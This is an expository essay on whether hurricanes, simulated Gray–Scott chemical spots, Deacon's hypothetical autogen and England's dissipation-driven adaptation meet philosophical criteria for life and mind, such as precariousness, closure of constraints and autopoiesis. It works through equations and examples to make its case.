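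They give the hurricane as a non-living example. It "feeds" off the temperature difference between the sea surface and the upper atmosphere, and it can dissipate if it loses an important component. It also keeps itself localised. Rising air in the eyewall keeps the pressure low at the centre, which draws more air toward the same place, and the storm's rotation resists sideways mixing with the drier air outside.

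Convection cells are also dissipative, but they are neither precarious nor individuated in Virgo's sense, since they re-form after a disturbance and fill whatever layer of fluid the pan contains. A candle flame is clearly precarious, because it stays out once someone blows it out, but the wick largely determines its position.

The way hurricanes begin is further evidence of their precariousness. Emanuel reports that, even in favourable conditions, they always develop from an existing disturbance. In a computer simulation he built with Richard Rotunno, a swirl of air grew into a hurricane only if it was strong and concentrated enough at the start. A weak swirl over the same sea died away. A warm sea is therefore not enough to produce a hurricane, and a storm that falls apart does not simply re-form where it was.

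Froese and colleagues use the example of self-sustaining chemical spots, which can survive in some conditions in which they could not have formed. They take this as a sign that a spot is helping to create the conditions for its own existence, and call it a strong criterion for autonomy. A hurricane seems to meet this criterion, and so does a lit candle in a room where no candle would light by itself. The criterion identifies systems that help maintain themselves, but it is a weak sign of anything closer to life.

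None of this means Virgo must hold that storms are alive. Froese and colleagues state that some members of the class lack properties that living systems have, and that living beings adaptively regulate their own maintenance. The family metaphor in the title of McGregor and Virgo's *Life and Its Close Relatives* (2011) fits such a class, because a member can share several traits with living systems but lack the one that matters for some purpose.

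### Precariousness in Di Paolo's sense

Virgo's test applies to the storm as a whole. A defender of the link between life and mind might want a stricter test, such as Ezequiel Di Paolo's definition of precariousness, which applies to the component processes. They are precarious if each would tend to run down without the network they form together, even if physical conditions were otherwise the same. The definition holds those conditions fixed because any process stops if it loses its energy supply, so a test that removed the supply would count every running machine as precarious.

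For a hurricane, the test is to stop the air from rising in the eyewall while the sea stays warm and the upper air stays cold. Air from all sides would then fill the low-pressure centre. Without a pressure difference, nothing would draw surface air inward, friction would slow the wind, and evaporation would fall to its level on an ordinary day. Stopping the inflow instead would have much the same result, because the eyewall would run out of warm, moist air. Each process needs the others even while the energy supply is still in place.

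Ordinary evaporation would continue, so the storm's processes would not all stop. But the same is true of an organism, since molecules still diffuse in a dead cell.

A later paper, *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023), divides precariousness into three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Enaction is the approach to cognition that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work on self-production. The paper's toy example is a glider in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. An "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. An "off" cell comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that recovers its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

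We can use the glider to give each of their terms a concrete meaning. *Systemic* fragility can be understood as the vulnerability of the whole pattern. At one point in its cycle, the glider has a row of three "on" cells with two more above it. If someone turns off the middle cell of that row, the grid is empty two steps later.

*Processual* fragility concerns the events that make up the pattern. An "on" cell with no "on" neighbours goes off at the next step. The cells of a glider come on and stay on only because of one another, so activity in any one would stop without the rest. Of the three, this is the closest to Di Paolo's earlier definition.

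*Thermodynamic* fragility is harder to find in a glider, because the Game of Life has no energy or friction. The grid never wears out and the rule always applies. To make a glider thermodynamically fragile, one would have to change the game so that the cells needed upkeep too. Beer and Di Paolo argue that the three kinds of fragility differ in which aspects of a system are built into its definition and which emerge. Only the emergent aspects can disintegrate without maintenance.

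A hurricane has all three kinds of fragility. It is systemically fragile because strong winds that change with height can tear it apart even over a warm sea. It is processually fragile because its inflow and ascent depend on each other. It is also thermodynamically fragile, since drag would use up most of its motion within a day if nothing replaced it. In this respect the hurricane is more like an organism than the glider is, because friction doesn't have to be added to its description.

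The hurricane may still be less fragile than an organism in one sense. Its water and air molecules persist without the storm, whereas many of the proteins in a cell break down quickly and the cell has to keep making new ones. In Beer and Di Paolo's terms, the storm's molecules are hardwired and its motion is emergent. So precariousness could exclude the hurricane if it required that a system's components also decay unless the system replaces them.

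This requirement has two drawbacks. First, the candle flame probably satisfies it at least partly, because burning remakes some of the short-lived components that sustain the flame, so the requirement would exclude the hurricane but admit the flame. Second, it depends on the system making its own components, which is the separate condition of self-production. On the ordinary readings, in which precariousness concerns organisation and activity, the hurricane is fully precarious.

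Precariousness could still be a necessary condition for mind, despite the hurricane example. Defenders of this condition argue that a system that cannot stop existing has nothing at stake in what it does. But a hurricane can also stop existing if the conditions it depends on are not met, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that this matters to it.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Philosophers of biology including Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno, Maël Montévil and Leonardo Bich look for the difference in organisation instead. They draw on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's cycle of work and constraints. When gas explodes in the open, its energy scatters, but inside a cylinder the explosion pushes a piston and does work. The cylinder is a constraint that channels the energy, and making it also takes work. People do that work for an engine, whereas a cell uses the energy its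 constraints channel to build and repair those constraints.

A constraint, more exactly, is something that shapes a process but stays the same while the process runs. The standard example is an enzyme, which changes the rate of a reaction without being used up in it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, gives the condition that a set of constraints must meet for closure: each one depends on some other constraint in the set and enables at least one other. In the simplest case,

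C₁ → C₂ → C₃ → C₁,

where each arrow means that one constraint channels a process on which the next depends for its upkeep. The heart, for instance, drives the blood that keeps the lungs alive, and the lungs supply the oxygen that the heart muscle needs.

Rider's *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* describes a system with this kind of closure as organisationally closed but thermodynamically open. Energy and matter constantly pass through it, while the structures that direct them depend on each other.

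What counts as a constraint also depends on the time scale. Rider explains that a red blood cell is a stable constraint for someone who studies the chemistry inside it, but part of the moving blood for someone who studies the circulation. This helps the hurricane's case, because an eyewall can keep its form for days, much longer than any parcel of air takes to rise through it. On that scale, the eyewall can count as a constraint even though it is made of moving air.

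A hurricane then seems to have at least three constraints:

- *The low-pressure centre* directs surface air inward.
- *The rotation* limits how far in the air can go and protects the moist core from dry air. Inflowing air sustains it, because air spins faster as it moves toward the centre, just as skaters do when they pull in their arms.
- *The eyewall* confines the rising air to a narrow ring. It depends on the inflow and rotation, and its warm column keeps the pressure low at the centre.

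On this description, each constraint depends on another and supports another. The hurricane has closure, or something very close to it.

Advocates of the approach have disagreed with this less than one might expect. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, accept that flames and hurricanes have organisational closure, meaning that a large-scale pattern and the small-scale motions within it sustain each other. In their view, such closure is enough to give a system norms, because the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. Later work tends to reserve closure for organisms. For example, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, present it as what sets biological systems apart. The change is easier to understand if closure requires several interdependent constraints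 rather than a single self-sustaining pattern.

### Whether a storm has parts with functions

The main requirement in the 2009 paper is differentiation. On this account, a part of a system has a function if it contributes to maintaining the system's organisation, that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part, and the system is organisationally differentiated. To be differentiated, a system must produce distinct structures, each in its own location, that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

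A cell qualifies because its membrane keeps molecules at workable concentrations, its DNA serves as a template for making proteins, and the cell makes and maintains both. Mossio and colleagues deny that a flame or a hurricane does anything similar. A flame may contain many kinds of molecule, but these don't have different functions. They all contribute to one large-scale pattern, which then makes a single contribution to keeping the process going.

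The reply works better for a flame than for a hurricane. Emanuel describes an inflow layer one or two kilometres deep, a sloping eyewall, a calm eye, a thin outflow layer at the top and spiral bands of rain. The storm makes these regions, they are in different places, and at least some contribute differently to its survival. A hurricane therefore appears to meet the definition of differentiation, read literally.

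Barandiaran argues that nothing has a function unless it can malfunction, because otherwise talk of functions would add nothing to a description of what happens. A heart can malfunction because it remains a heart for a while after it stops pumping. A surgeon can still examine, repair or replace it, and we can compare what it is doing with what the rest of the body needs from it. An eyewall, however, consists of the activity that is supposedly its function. It can weaken, but if air stops rising in it, no eyewall remains to malfunction.

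Organisms can also lose one function and reorganise around the loss. Mossio and colleagues use the example of sight. Many activities may depend on it, but a blind person can live by finding food and moving around in other ways. Something a little like this happens in intense hurricanes when a second eyewall forms outside the first, cuts off its inflow and replaces it. However, the new eyewall has the same role in the same circulation, so the storm is still sustained in the same way.

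The reply that appeals to differentiated parts can therefore separate hurricanes from organisms only if a "part" is a structure that can persist, at least briefly, when it fails to contribute to the system. Membranes and enzymes meet this stricter condition. Whether or not the condition is relevant to minds, it is a plausible requirement for having functions, because it lets us distinguish what a part is from how well it works.

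### How much closure admits

Critics object that too many things satisfy closure, including the water cycle. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea through rivers. Each stage supplies the next, and the cycle continues as long as the sun shines. If mutual dependence makes a system alive, then the water cycle seems to be alive.

The water cycle is a closed loop of processes, but it has no set of constraints that maintain one another. A constraint affects a process without being transformed by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction without turning into the reacting molecules. Vapour, cloud and rain are stages of the same water, and each turns into the next, so they are not constraints on it. The landscape does constrain the water, since valleys direct rivers toward the sea, and rivers even cut their own beds. But a dry riverbed can keep its shape for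 centuries, and mountains do not depend on rain. This argument does not apply to the hurricane, whose rotation and eyewall shape the flow of air and disappear when that flow stops.

Rider discusses other counterexamples raised by the philosopher Justin Garson. In one, a gas leak in a laboratory knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. Knocking out scientists helps the leak persist, but hardly anyone would call this its function. In another, panic attacks make a person more nervous and so more likely to have further attacks. A simple organisational theory would imply that the attacks have a function, although a panic disorder looks like a clear case of something going wrong.

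The gas leak is easier to deal with. The unconscious scientists do not maintain the crack in the pipe, so the example lacks closure, a network of constraints that depend on each other. It counts against the simplified definition that Garson attacks, under which anything that contributes to its own persistence has a function. Panic disorder is harder to exclude because it occurs in a body that does have closure. A defender would have to show that the attacks do not help to maintain the body, even if they help to maintain the disorder.

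Rider's main defence is that critics mistake closure of constraints for a definition of life, when they should judge it as a general model that guides research. Models usually give up some realism or precision to cover more cases, so it is unsurprising that this one fits some odd cases. One of his examples is a study of breast tissue by Maël Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, who grew cells in a three-dimensional culture and modelled how the cells and the surrounding fibres constrained each other. Researchers can add or remove constraints in such a system to learn what each one does.

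This is a reasonable defence of closure as a tool for biologists, but it concedes a point that the argument about minds needs. A model that covers more than organisms may still be good at predicting how tissue grows. Since it may also cover storms, however, it cannot be the reason for denying a mind to whatever it excludes.

Montévil and Mossio speak of a "tendency to closure", which systems can have to different extents. This could supply the measurable property that a continuum from storms to organisms requires, since a hurricane would have a handful of constraints that depend on each other and a bacterium would have a great many. But other researchers have applied closure to ecosystems, including the small community of organisms that lives in the rainwater held by a bromeliad, a tropical plant with cupped leaves. That community contains every constraint in each of its bacteria, plus the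 ones that connect its members, so a simple count would rank the community above the bacterium.

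## Self-sustaining chemical spots and the condition of self-production

Some chemical reactions make the molecules that carry them out, whereas a hurricane organises water and air that it did not make. These reactions can form small spots that last longer than any of the molecules in them. Such a spot may be the simplest system that meets the condition of self-production.

### The Gray–Scott model

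Researchers usually study these spots in a computer model called the Gray–Scott system. It has two chemicals on a flat surface, a food A and a catalyst B that speeds up its own production. There are two reactions:

A + 2B → 3B

B → P

In the first reaction, two molecules of B convert one molecule of A into another B. In the second, B decays into an inert product P, which leaves the system. Fresh A arrives everywhere on the surface, as if the surface lay in a solution of it.

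Let a and b be the concentrations of A and B at a given point. Froese and colleagues write the equations for them as

∂a/∂t = D_A∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = D_B∇²b + ab² − kb.

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a concentration changes. The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- *D_A∇²a* and *D_B∇²b* describe diffusion, which brings a chemical to points where it is scarcer than in the area around them. D_A and D_B set its speed.
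- *ab²* is the rate of the reaction that makes B. It depends on b twice because two molecules of B have to meet one of A.
- *r(1 − a)* is the supply of A. The solution outside has a concentration of 1, so A arrives fastest where the reaction has used up the most.
- *kb* is the decay of B.

If we ignore diffusion, B increases only where ab² is greater than kb, which means ab must be greater than k. A trace of B does not meet this condition, so it dies out even where food is plentiful. The reaction therefore needs a seed, as a hydrogen fire does.

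Near the centre of a spot, B forms faster than it decays, and the surplus diffuses toward the edge, where decay is faster than formation. The spot keeps its size when the surplus matches the net loss around it. Its B is continually replaced, since a molecule lasts 1/k time units on average. In one simulation k was 0.0942, which gives a lifetime of about 11 units, so a spot that lasted 1,000 units would replace its B nearly a hundred times.

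The arrangement in space matters too. Suppose B were spread evenly over the surface. Diffusion would then change nothing, and a steady state would require ab = k and r(1 − a) = kb. Together these give

a(1 − a) = k²/r.

The left side can never exceed 1/4, so an even mixture can sustain itself only if r is at least 4k². In the same simulation r was 0.032 and 4k² was about 0.0355, so no even mixture could have lasted. Spots did last, because each drew in food from the emptier surface around it.

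A pattern can sometimes survive only a narrow range of conditions. *Gray-Scott Model at F 0.0140, k 0.0570*, a web page of simulation results, reports that at one rate of food supply, patterns can sustain themselves only up to a decay setting of about 0.0561. At 0.0570, less than 2 percent higher, almost every starting pattern dies out immediately.

### How the spots behave

Froese and colleagues used a "virtual pipette" to add or remove chemicals near a spot. When they added food, the spot moved toward it, and when they removed chemicals, the spot moved away. A spot that received too much food divided in two. They could chase spots around the surface with the pipette, but if the pipette came too close too quickly, the spot could no longer sustain itself and disappeared.

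A spot moves because B forms faster on the side with more food and decays on the other side. The same process keeps spots apart. Each spot depletes the food around it, so its neighbours grow more slowly on the side that faces it.

In uniform surroundings a spot stays where it is. To make spots move without an outside prompt, Froese and colleagues changed the model in two ways. In one version, the waste product P stays on the surface for a while and slows the reaction that makes B. A spot with slightly more waste on one side grows away from that side and leaves a trail of waste behind it, and this trail keeps it moving. One spot spiralled into an area full of waste and disappeared.

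In the other version, another catalyst, C, feeds on B. C forms a tail behind the spot, and the two travel together because B keeps growing on the side away from C. Froese and colleagues use this tail to answer the objection that simple dissipative structures have no parts with distinct functions. The tail is a separate structure, it makes the pair move, and the spot can survive without it.

They also tested whether the movement was useful by removing the food from a randomly chosen square on one half of the surface every 1,000 time units. The tailed spots persisted in that half because they recolonised the cleared squares faster, while the plain spots crowded them out in the undisturbed half. This is good evidence that tails can help a population, but weaker evidence that a tail helps to maintain the spot that carries it, since C consumes that spot's B without providing it any chemical benefit.

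### Survival as evidence of self-production

A spot's ability to survive where none could have formed is evidence of self-production. If two patches of surface have the same food supply and decay rate, but B persists on the one that starts with a spot and never appears on the bare one, outside conditions cannot explain the difference. The B already there must contribute to its own persistence. In the equations, it does so because its concentration is high enough for B to form faster than it decays.

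This test is not enough by itself, because the case for self-production depends on the turnover of material as well as on survival. An iron bar can stay magnetic after someone removes the strong field that magnetised it, even though it would never have become magnetic without that field. But the bar does not produce itself, because its iron atoms remain in place. The B in a spot constantly decays, so the spot can last only if new B replaces it, and the only source of new B in the model is the reaction that B catalyses.

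Froese and colleagues do not present the model as realistic chemistry for the early Earth or as a model of an actual living system. The spots move as a side effect of growth, whereas organisms have specialised processes that regulate their behaviour. Spots can pass on only a few differences, such as having a tail, and chemicals diffuse through them. Froese and colleagues also leave open whether such structures could keep becoming more complex, as living things have.

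### Competition for heat, and droplets that move

The surface in these simulations has no temperature. Bartlett and Bullock (2015), in *Emergence of Competition between Different Dissipative Structures*, placed the Gray–Scott reaction in a simulated fluid with a warm bottom and a cold top, so that spots and convection could form in the same place. The reaction ran faster where the fluid was warmer, and the flow carried the chemicals around. They then varied how much heat the reaction released or absorbed:

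- With no heat released or absorbed, convection proceeded as usual. B filled the warm bottom of the fluid, stripes and dividing spots formed higher up, and only A remained near the cold top.
- When the reaction released heat, the warmth sped it up and so produced more heat. B spread through the whole fluid, and the temperature kept rising.
- When the reaction absorbed a great deal of heat and its rate depended only weakly on temperature, spots and convection began to interfere with each other.

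In this last case, the spots cooled the fluid until most of them could no longer persist. The large temperature difference between the fluid and the hot bottom sometimes set off a plume of rising warm fluid. Spots multiplied around the plume and absorbed so much heat that the plume died out, and then the spots declined too. This cycle repeated indefinitely.

Bartlett and Bullock call this behaviour "almost ecological" because it resembles organisms competing for the same food. The comparison is fair, but the behaviour requires only two processes that draw on one limited supply of heat. Bartlett later modelled reactions that hold their temperature roughly steady, which can also happen without anything like a thermostat. If a reaction absorbs heat and speeds up as it warms, any warming makes it absorb heat faster, which brings the temperature back down.

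Froese and colleagues cite experiments by the chemist Martin Hanczyc and others in which real oil droplets in water also move by themselves and can follow chemical gradients. A droplet expels waste as it reacts and starts to move once the waste makes its surroundings uneven, much like the simulated spots that leave a trail of waste.

But a droplet is further from self-production than a spot. Although it has a sharp boundary, the experimenter supplies the oil, and the droplet uses up its fuel without making more. So a system's ability to move toward favourable conditions is poor evidence that it produces itself.

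### The criteria of autopoiesis

In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) takes from a 1979 book by Varela three defining features of autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's term for self-production. A spot can be tested for each feature.

*The processes depend on one another recursively.* A spot meets this condition minimally, because the reaction needs B and B exists only because of the reaction. A cell has thousands of interdependent reactions, whereas a spot has one reaction that makes its own catalyst.

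*The processes form a unity.* A spot has no sharp edge and does not begin or end at an exact moment, but its own reaction and diffusion keep it in one place, and it remains distinct from its neighbours.

*The processes determine how the system can interact with its environment.* A spot's chemistry determines how it responds to food, waste and other spots, and the spot does not respond to chemicals that have no effect on its reactions.

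A spot has no membrane. Varela and the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi held that a self-producing network is alive only if it makes a physical boundary that encloses it. Maturana and Varela had already argued that autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up their own production, cannot be autopoietic, because the reaction takes place where a container confines it and does not make that container.

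That is true of chemicals in a beaker but not of a spot. The surface extends well beyond the spot, and B would spread across it if formation and decay did not keep B in place. Maturana and Varela's reason for excluding autocatalysis therefore does not exclude the spot.

A better argument for the membrane requirement is that a membrane controls what enters and leaves. Froese and colleagues reply that a simple sealed compartment would be a problem for early life because it would keep food out and waste in. Modern cells avoid this only because proteins in their membranes move particular molecules across. They hold that a cell is a unit because its processes depend on one another, and that a chemical gradient can sometimes mark off such a unit well enough.

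García-Valdecasas adds that Varela wanted to define life by its processes, whatever materials they involve, so it seems arbitrary to insist on one kind of physical structure. The question remains open. In 2024, Kliska and Nehaniv built a new computer model to examine whether self-producing entities strictly need a spatial boundary (*Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*).

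Another criticism is that a membrane would not be enough, since "confinement isn't unity, only proximity", as Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi write in *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*. A growing cell also has to make wall material at the right rate. If its volume doubles and its shape stays the same, its surface has to grow by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. A theory that simply assumes this coordination leaves out much of what it was supposed to explain.

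Like a membrane, a chemical spot holds its components together, but unlike a membrane, it cannot select what passes through. It still meets the usual definition of self-production, which requires only that a system make the components that set it apart. Selecting what passes through matters more for coping with changes in the surroundings, which is closer to adaptivity. The condition of self-production therefore excludes hurricanes but includes chemical spots, which hardly anyone would credit with a mind.

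### Self-production without purposes

García-Valdecasas uses autocatalysis to argue that autopoiesis cannot explain purpose. Maturana and Varela originally called living systems purposeless, so they would have agreed. But Varela changed his mind, and in an article published after his death, he and Andreas Weber claimed that living systems have "intrinsic teleology", meaning that they are directed toward ends of their own.

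García-Valdecasas describes a loop in which one molecule speeds up the production of a second, the second does the same for a third, and the third for the first. Apart from having no physical boundary, the loop has the defining features of autopoiesis. But he thinks a process has a purpose only if an individual benefits from it, and he finds no such individual here. The new molecules are different individuals from the ones that helped make them, and the type of molecule and the set as a whole are only abstractions. The loop also uses up the materials it depends on.

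This argument is less convincing when applied to a spot. A spot is a particular thing in a particular place, and its reaction sustains it. It does not exhaust its food if the supply is steady, and an animal would also starve without a supply. García-Valdecasas's broader claim that self-organising processes undermine themselves relies on the controversial principle of maximum entropy production.

His conclusion may still be right. A spot's reaction helps the spot persist, but that does not show that it happens for the spot's sake. Someone who thinks it does would need to explain what "purpose" adds to the equations, which already predict everything the spot does.

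### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who proposes linking two self-organising processes so that each supplies and limits the other, has described a system of this kind that he thinks does have a purpose. He calls it an *autogen*, and it resembles a virus that needs no host. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, describe how it would work. In outline, two catalysts, X and Y, help to make each other from raw materials S₁ and S₂, and one of the reactions also yields a by-product, G:

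S₁ → X, with Y as the catalyst

S₂ → Y + G, with X as the catalyst

Molecules of G tend to fit together into a closed shell, as the proteins around a virus do. The autogen then goes through a cycle:

1. X and Y multiply, and G builds up wherever they are most active.
2. The molecules of G form a shell, which is likely to enclose some X and Y.
3. The reactions inside stop, and the autogen becomes inert.
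4. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, X and Y start reacting again and make more G. The shell re-forms, and the fragments may produce two or more new autogens.

The catalysts replenish the G that the shell needs to grow. The shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart and stops them before they use up the raw materials outside.

Unlike a spot, the autogen can therefore stay dormant without food and use new molecules to rebuild itself after damage. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that the dependence between the two processes persists through each cycle even though the molecules change. They call this dependence a *hologenic constraint* and regard it as the individual that benefits from the repairs.

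They also distinguish a target from a state in which change merely stops. Sugar spreads through tea until it is evenly mixed, which takes no work, whereas lifting a cup takes work against gravity. They think an autogen's repairs are more like lifting the cup, because the repairs counter the tendency of its parts to disperse.

A closed autogen also looks like a state in which change merely stops, which weakens this argument. Every step toward closure is an ordinary chemical reaction, and the autogen stays closed because its contents can react no further. Aluminium is partly similar. Its surface reacts with oxygen to form a thin layer that blocks further reaction. Scratching the layer exposes metal, which reacts until a new layer covers it, but hardly anyone would say that aluminium repairs itself for its own benefit.

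Defenders can point out that aluminium does not make more aluminium, whereas an autogen makes all the components it needs to start again. This difference makes the autogen a better example of self-production than a spot. But it is unclear why making more components should turn an ordinary reaction into a purposeful one.

The autogen also fits awkwardly with the thermodynamic criterion of mind, because no energy flows through an inert autogen and its shell holds together without any such flow. García-Valdecasas and Deacon accept that an autogen is not alive in the way a constantly metabolising cell is, and that it has no cognition or subjective experience. Deacon and colleagues add that a simple autogen is equally likely to break open whether or not raw materials are nearby. It can therefore open where it cannot rebuild itself.

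### What chemists have and have not made

Researchers have produced several pieces of these systems in the laboratory. In 1994 the physicist Kyoung Lee and colleagues reported spots that divided in a real chemical reaction. *Dissipative self-assembly, competition and inhibition in a self-reproducing protocell model* (2020) describes vesicles, small membrane-bound sacs, that catalyse their own formation. The researchers then added a reaction that destroys the vesicles' building blocks, so the vesicles had to form continually to persist. The vesicles competed for the same raw material with micelles, which are smaller clusters of similar molecules, and predominated in alkaline conditions, while micelles predominated in neutral ones.

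The autogen has less experimental support. Deacon and colleagues call it "only conceptual", though they think chemists could probably make one because both of its component processes are common. In 2024 García-Valdecasas and Deacon still described it as a "molecular thought experiment". To make one, chemists would need a pair of catalysts whose by-product forms shells quickly enough to trap both catalysts before they drift apart. They would then need to break the shells open in fresh raw materials and check, over several cycles, that the new shells contained newly made copies of both catalysts.

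## Driven particles and England's theory of dissipation-driven adaptation

Chemical spots and Deacon's autogen both need a seed, and neither model explains how matter would first get into such an arrangement. The physicist Jeremy England, who developed his theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a general mechanism called *dissipative adaptation*, or dissipation-driven adaptation. When an outside force keeps pushing a large collection of particles around, he expects them to drift toward arrangements that formed by absorbing a lot of work and releasing it as heat.

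If England is right, a flow of energy both sustains ordered structures and affects which ones appear. The structures come to fit the force that drives them, somewhat as organisms fit their surroundings.

### Heat and irreversibility

The theory starts from the difference between a process and its reverse. A film of two colliding molecules looks normal played backward, but a film of a burning match does not, even though its molecules obey the same laws. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived an exact relation between this asymmetry and heat.

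Let γ be a particular sequence of arrangements that a system passes through, and γ* the same sequence in reverse. P(γ) is the probability that the system follows the forward sequence if it starts at the beginning, and P(γ*) the probability that it follows the reverse sequence if it starts at the end. If the system releases heat Q to surroundings at temperature T on the forward path, then

P(γ)/P(γ*) = e^(Q/kT),

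where k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is roughly the energy of random molecular jostling, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A path that releases no heat is as likely as its reverse. One that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely, and one that releases 100 kT is about 3 × 10⁴³ times as likely. A burning match releases vastly more than that, so nobody has ever seen one unburn.

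Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) start from this relation in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. It holds even when a time-varying outside force keeps the system far from equilibrium, as long as the force follows its schedule backward for the reverse process.

### The least heat a replicator can release

Nobody can track every molecule in a bacterium, so England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the relation to whole groups of arrangements. Let I stand for every arrangement that a microbiologist would describe as one bacterium in broth, and II for every arrangement with two. Averaging over all paths from I to II gives

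Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln[P(I→II)/P(II→I)].

Here Q is the average heat released, and ΔS is the change in the entropy of the bacteria and broth, in units of k. The left side is the total entropy produced. The ordinary second law requires only that this total be at least zero. England's version sets a higher minimum for changes that are harder to reverse.

For a simple replicator, let g be the rate at which each one makes a copy and δ the rate at which a copy falls back into its raw materials. If making a copy releases heat q and changes the entropy of the system by Δs, then

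q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ).

A replicator that makes copies 1,000 times as fast as they decay must produce at least ln 1,000 (about 6.9) units of entropy per copy.

Of two otherwise similar replicators, the one that releases more heat can therefore grow faster. But the bound involves only the ratio of g to δ. If both rates double, net growth doubles and the minimum heat stays the same, so a more fragile replicator can grow faster without releasing more heat. England's example is a self-replicating RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and forms one new bond per copy. Such a bond lasts about four years in water, which gives a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole, while the reaction releases about 10. A DNA bond lasts some 30 million years. To replicate at the same speed by the same reaction, DNA would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction supplies. Cells copy DNA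 much faster, but they use enzymes that clamp onto the strand, which changes both the reaction and its reverse.

The calculation for the bacterium *E. coli* requires an estimate of an absurdly small probability, that two cells will turn back into one within the 20 minutes that a division takes. England reasons as follows:

1. A growing cell is very unlikely to pause for 20 minutes. A likelier route is that one cell divides slightly early and one of its daughters then falls apart.
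2. Falling apart into food is less likely than merely breaking all the bonds that link the building blocks of the cell's proteins. A bacterium has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years.
3. The probability of breaking them all in time implies a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond. The entropy cost of assembling the new cell is at most about 10 units per bond, so irreversibility accounts for most of the requirement.

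A bacterium growing at its maximum rate in rich broth releases about 220 kT per bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule per division, which is between five and six times the estimated minimum. The true minimum is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out other unlikely steps such as turning carbon dioxide back into oxygen.

England notes that the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same amount of heat, and he expects the speeds of particular reactions to limit its growth much more than the second law does. He also told MIT News that bacteria are unlikely to evolve the most efficient growth rate possible, since they have many tasks besides replication.

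In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived the relation again from different assumptions and concluded that it rests on sound physical ideas and could support England's biological discussion. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises a milder doubt, that the usual balance between entropy produced inside a system and entropy crossing its boundary may make a generalised second law unnecessary.

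The formula with g and δ has run into more serious trouble. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) extends the bound to any number of replicators and identifies a thermodynamic inconsistency in the result. The chemistry suggests where the difficulty lies. Let R be a replicator and F its food:

R + F → 2R

The reverse of this reaction is 2R → R + F, which needs two replicators to meet. A single replicator that decays on its own undergoes R → F, which is the reverse of a replicator forming spontaneously from food. England assumed that decay undoes copying, but the decay measured in a test tube usually does not. This objection doesn't affect Crooks's relation or the general inequality for I and II, because both compare a process with its actual reverse.

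### Comparing two possible outcomes

A bound on heat cannot predict what a system will do. To get closer to a prediction, England and his colleagues compared two outcomes of the same process, a step he developed into the thesis of dissipative adaptation in 2015. Suppose a system starts in arrangement i and may reach either j or k within a certain time. Crooks's relation then gives

P(i→j)/P(i→k) = A × B × C,

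with

A = e^(−(E_j − E_k)/kT)

B = P(j→i)/P(k→i)

C = ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩_(i→k) / ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩_(i→j).

*Factor A* depends on the energies of the two outcomes, E_j and E_k, and makes the lower-energy outcome more likely. In an undriven system that has had a long time to settle, only this factor remains.

*Factor B* compares the chances of getting back to i from each outcome, with the force running backward. It reflects the barriers between i and the outcomes. A low barrier makes the trip easier in both directions, so an outcome that is easy to leave is also more likely to be reached in a limited time.

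*Factor C* depends on W, the work that the outside force does on the system, averaged over the possible paths. It favours an outcome if the system reliably absorbs a lot of work on its way there.

Suppose j and k are equal in energy and accessibility, so that A and B are both 1. Which is more likely then depends on the history of absorbed work, because an outside push can lift a system over a barrier that random jostling would hardly ever get it across. If the energy then leaves as heat, it is no longer available to push the system back, so the change tends to last.

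How much work a group of particles absorbs depends on its arrangement. A child's swing takes up the most energy when the pushes match its natural frequency, and any cluster of particles has natural frequencies that depend on its shape. Perunov and colleagues therefore expect driven matter to pass through shapes whose natural frequencies happen to match that of the driving force, and the resulting structure to reflect that history.

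England has illustrated the idea with an experiment in which chemists shook a solution of small ring-shaped molecules for days. The rings stacked into fibres that grew at their ends. Shaking snapped the fibres, and the extra ends sped up growth. Fibres of six-part rings snapped more readily, which let them compete with fibres of seven-part rings, which normally grew faster.

### A particle with two exits

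Perunov and colleagues use a model simple enough to work through by hand. A particle sits in the middle one of three hollows of equal energy, and a barrier of, say, 10 kT separates the middle hollow from each of its neighbours. The chance of a hop is proportional to e^(−barrier/kT), so the particle is equally likely to go left or right.

An outside force now moves the left hollow and its barrier up and down together, by 5 kT in each direction, while the middle and right stay fixed. Because the left hollow and its barrier move together, the climb back from that hollow is always 10 kT. Returning is equally hard from either side, so the two outcomes differ only in the driving.

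When the left barrier is at its lowest, it is 5 kT high and the right barrier is 10 kT high, so the particle is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to hop left as right. The left barrier is sometimes higher than the right one, and averaged over a whole cycle, the particle is about 27 times as likely to hop left. Its first hop is therefore to the left about 96 percent of the time.

Hops to the left also release heat. At the best moment for such a hop, the particle drops 5 kT into the lowered hollow and gives off that energy. The force supplies this energy by lifting the hollow, with the particle inside, back to its average level. Hops to the right release no heat.

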